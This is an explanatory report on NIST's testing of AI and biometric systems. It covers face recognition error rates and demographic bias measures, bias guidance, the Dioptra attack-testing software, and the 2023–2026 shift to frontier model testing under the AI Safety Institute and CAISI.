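The Security Industry Association (2021) and three other business groups had asked appropriators in a letter to fully fund the FRVT's staff, equipment and facilities. They wrote that limits on laboratory equipment and personnel kept the team from doing as many assessments as it could, and they wanted it to test algorithms in the cloud, where agencies often run them. The groups represent companies that benefit from the free government test, so they had an interest in expanding it. Congress set aside no money for the FRVT.

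### How the face recognition test works

The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* divides facial recognition into three steps. The software finds a face in an image, turns its features into a template and compares that template with others. The comparison produces a similarity score, and the software reports a match if the score is above a threshold. Grother explains in slides on NIST's tests that the owner of a real system chooses the threshold.

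To take part in the FRVT, a developer sends NIST a finished algorithm. The main tracks accept one every four months, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016). NIST charges nothing and does not require the developer to reveal how the algorithm works. It keeps the test photographs private, which prevents developers from tuning their software to them (NIST, 2025). The tests cover both one-to-one matching, as when a passport gate checks a traveler against a single photograph, and one-to-many matching, as when police search a mugshot database.

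The software can wrongly match photographs of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false non-match).

Suppose NIST takes 2 million pairs of photographs that show different people, half from group A and half from group B, and sets the threshold so that 60 pairs score above it. The overall false match rate is then 0.00003, the rate that NIST's *FRTE Demographics* uses when it compares false matches between groups. If 6 of the false matches are in group A and 54 are in group B, the rate for B is nine times the rate for A at the same threshold. NIST also tests 100,000 pairs that show the same person. If 300 of them score below the threshold, the false non-match rate is 0.3 percent. Raising the threshold would reduce the false matches but increase the false non-matches.

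These small rates add up in a search. If the police search a database of 1,000 people for someone who is not in it, and everyone involved is from group B, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000054)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If everyone is from group A, it is about 0.6 percent. The formula, from NIST (2022), applies to software that searches by making separate one-to-one comparisons. Some products search differently.

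### What changed in the test in 2022 and 2023

NIST had published its first large study of demographic differences in December 2019. NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs and found that most were more accurate for some groups than for others.

A draft follow-up appeared on 12 July 2022, four months after the act. Much of it covers how to express such differences as a single number, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. NIST's leading candidate measure divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, so 1 means parity. In the example above, the geometric mean of 6 and 54 is 18 (the square root of 6 × 54), so the result is 54 ÷ 18 = 3.

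For the algorithms NIST had tested, the results for false non-matches were almost all between 1 and 2, while those for false matches ranged from just over 6 to more than 300. The software failed to recognize people at fairly similar rates across groups, but it was much more likely to mistake one person for another in some groups than in others. False matches are the more worrying error in a police search because they can implicate an innocent person.

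How fair an algorithm appears can depend on the measure used. Corsight AI announced that its algorithm had equal false match rates for Black and white test groups, and an executive called the argument that face recognition cannot be fair "frozen in time". But on NIST's measure, which covers more groups, Corsight's highest false match rate was about 20 times the geometric mean.

NIST kept up with demand. By February 2023 it had evaluated more than 300 one-to-many algorithms from over 100 developers, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Idemia's algorithm correctly matched 99.88 percent of 12 million faces in the mugshot category.

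The clearest response to the committee's list came on 20 September 2023, almost a year after FY2022 ended. In a report on software that detects defects in face photographs, NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* project assessed seven algorithms from five developers on 20 measures of image quality. Image quality also affects fairness, because underexposed photographs of dark-skinned people cause more false non-matches.

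NIST delivered least on template protection, and its current list of face tests has no track for it. In *Privacy in the Age of Biometrics*, Romine (2022) told a House subcommittee that some kinds of cryptography could let software process biometric databases without decrypting them. He was describing general research by NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which he directed, not a test that face recognition vendors could enter.

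In August 2023 NIST retired the FRVT name, which it had used since 1999. It split the program into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, which covers identity, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation, which covers matters such as age and image quality. The procedures for taking part stayed the same. A law of 9 August 2022, now in the U.S. Code as *Biometrics research and testing*, requires NIST to run a program in which vendors can test biometric technologies.

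The main limitation is that NIST tests algorithms in isolation. Results in use also depend on the size of the database, the quality of the photographs and the training of the people who review matches, according to a Maryland General Assembly document. In the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, 233 of 503 algorithms were more than 99 percent accurate on carefully posed photographs, but none were on unposed ones. In 2024 the US Commission on Civil Rights recommended that NIST create a testing protocol for agencies to use when they set up their own systems, according to Biometric Update's *US needs facial recognition legislation, NIST guidance to protect civil rights*.

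### Bias guidance, attack software and data sets

In March 2022 NIST published Special Publication 1270, its guidance on bias in AI. Tabassi said in her September 2022 testimony that it described concepts and challenges and gave preliminary guidance for dealing with them. NIST sorts bias into systemic, computational and human. In a bank's lending model, for example, systemic bias could come from decades of unequal lending recorded in the data, computational bias from a sample with too few young borrowers, and human bias from a loan officer who trusts the score too much. NIST's main point is that developers concentrate on computational bias and overlook the other two.

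The guidance does not measure any particular system. When Tabassi testified, NIST was starting a project to try out the ideas on credit decisions. She did not mention it when she returned to Congress in October 2023 with *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*.

Dioptra is NIST's software for testing machine learning models against attacks. An attacker might alter a few pixels in a picture of a stop sign so that a model reads it as a speed limit sign. With Dioptra, a researcher can measure a model's accuracy on normal images, run such an attack, measure again, then add a defense and see how much accuracy returns. The data, model, attack and defense are separate modules, so the researcher can change one and hold the rest constant. NIST was still building Dioptra in September 2022 and had released it publicly on GitHub by October 2023. Neither testimony includes results from it.

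NIST also runs evaluations in which many research teams work on the same data. The best known is the Text REtrieval Conference, which evaluates search technology. NIST supplies a shared collection of material and scores each team's results, so differences reflect the methods, not the data. A 2010 NIST study estimated that the conference had saved American internet users more than 3 billion hours of searching between 1999 and 2009. Other evaluations cover manipulated media and the recognition of activities in video. NIST, other US agencies and the United Kingdom sponsored a $1.6 million prize competition for technologies that protect privacy when people share and analyze data. The winners presented their work in March 2023.

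### What the FY2022 money can explain

Tabassi did not link any of this work to FY2022 funds in either testimony. The dates are only a rough guide to whether the full-year appropriation could have paid for it.

| Work | Date | Could the March 2022 appropriation have paid for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias guidance | March 2022 | Hardly, since NIST published it the month the act passed |
| Draft on demographic differences | July 2022 | For the last months of work |
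| Dioptra | Unfinished in September 2022, public by October 2023 | In part |
| Privacy prize | Announced December 2021, winners shown March 2023 | In part |
| Face image quality report | September 2023 | Possibly for early work; FY2023 money is likelier for the rest |

NIST best met the instruction by comparing systems. The FRVT and the search evaluations let outsiders rank competing products or methods on the same data. But both existed long before the act, and they cover specific tasks. In October 2023, NIST had nothing similar for general-purpose chatbots, and a working group of about 1,000 volunteers was still helping it write guidelines for testing generative AI before release.

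Dioptra was a real addition to NIST's work on testing, though it deals only with security. Tabassi told Congress that each characteristic of trustworthy AI needs its own set of measurements, and for most of them NIST was still documenting definitions and methods. NIST did less to help people train systems. Its evaluation data are useful for training, but in October 2023 it was still planning to add a selection of public data sets to its online resource center.

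"Model AI behavior" is the hardest phrase to judge because Congress never explained it. If it means tools that predict how a system will act, neither testimony describes any. If it means describing behavior in words, NIST's bias guidance, explainability publications and draft classification of attacks all count.

In 2022 NIST's Tabassi called the agency's efforts "only a small portion" of the research needed to test and evaluate trustworthy AI, and she repeated the point in 2023. An agency that wants a larger budget has reason to say this, but the size of the laboratory supports her. Romine said the laboratory had a budget of $120 million a year and nearly 400 employees, and it also had to cover cybersecurity, cryptography and voting systems.

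### The AI Safety Institute and its successor

NIST's testing of the most advanced models grew out of later executive branch decisions. The government founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after President Biden's executive order on AI. When the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

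CAISI depends on agreements with developers for access to models before release. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CIO Dive, the new agreements let the government evaluate models before and after public release. CAISI needs no such agreement to evaluate Chinese models with downloadable weights. NIST lists 2026 evaluations of three of these models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

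Some of the newer work resembles the FRVT. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that in July 2026 NIST introduced an AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data available only to NIST's test. Outside companies now build tests too. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It was Scale's first benchmark under a partnership with the center, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls CAISSI.

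NIST publishes face recognition error rates and its method for calculating them. The government has been less open about its plans for testing frontier models. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for such testing in August 2026 but had still not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
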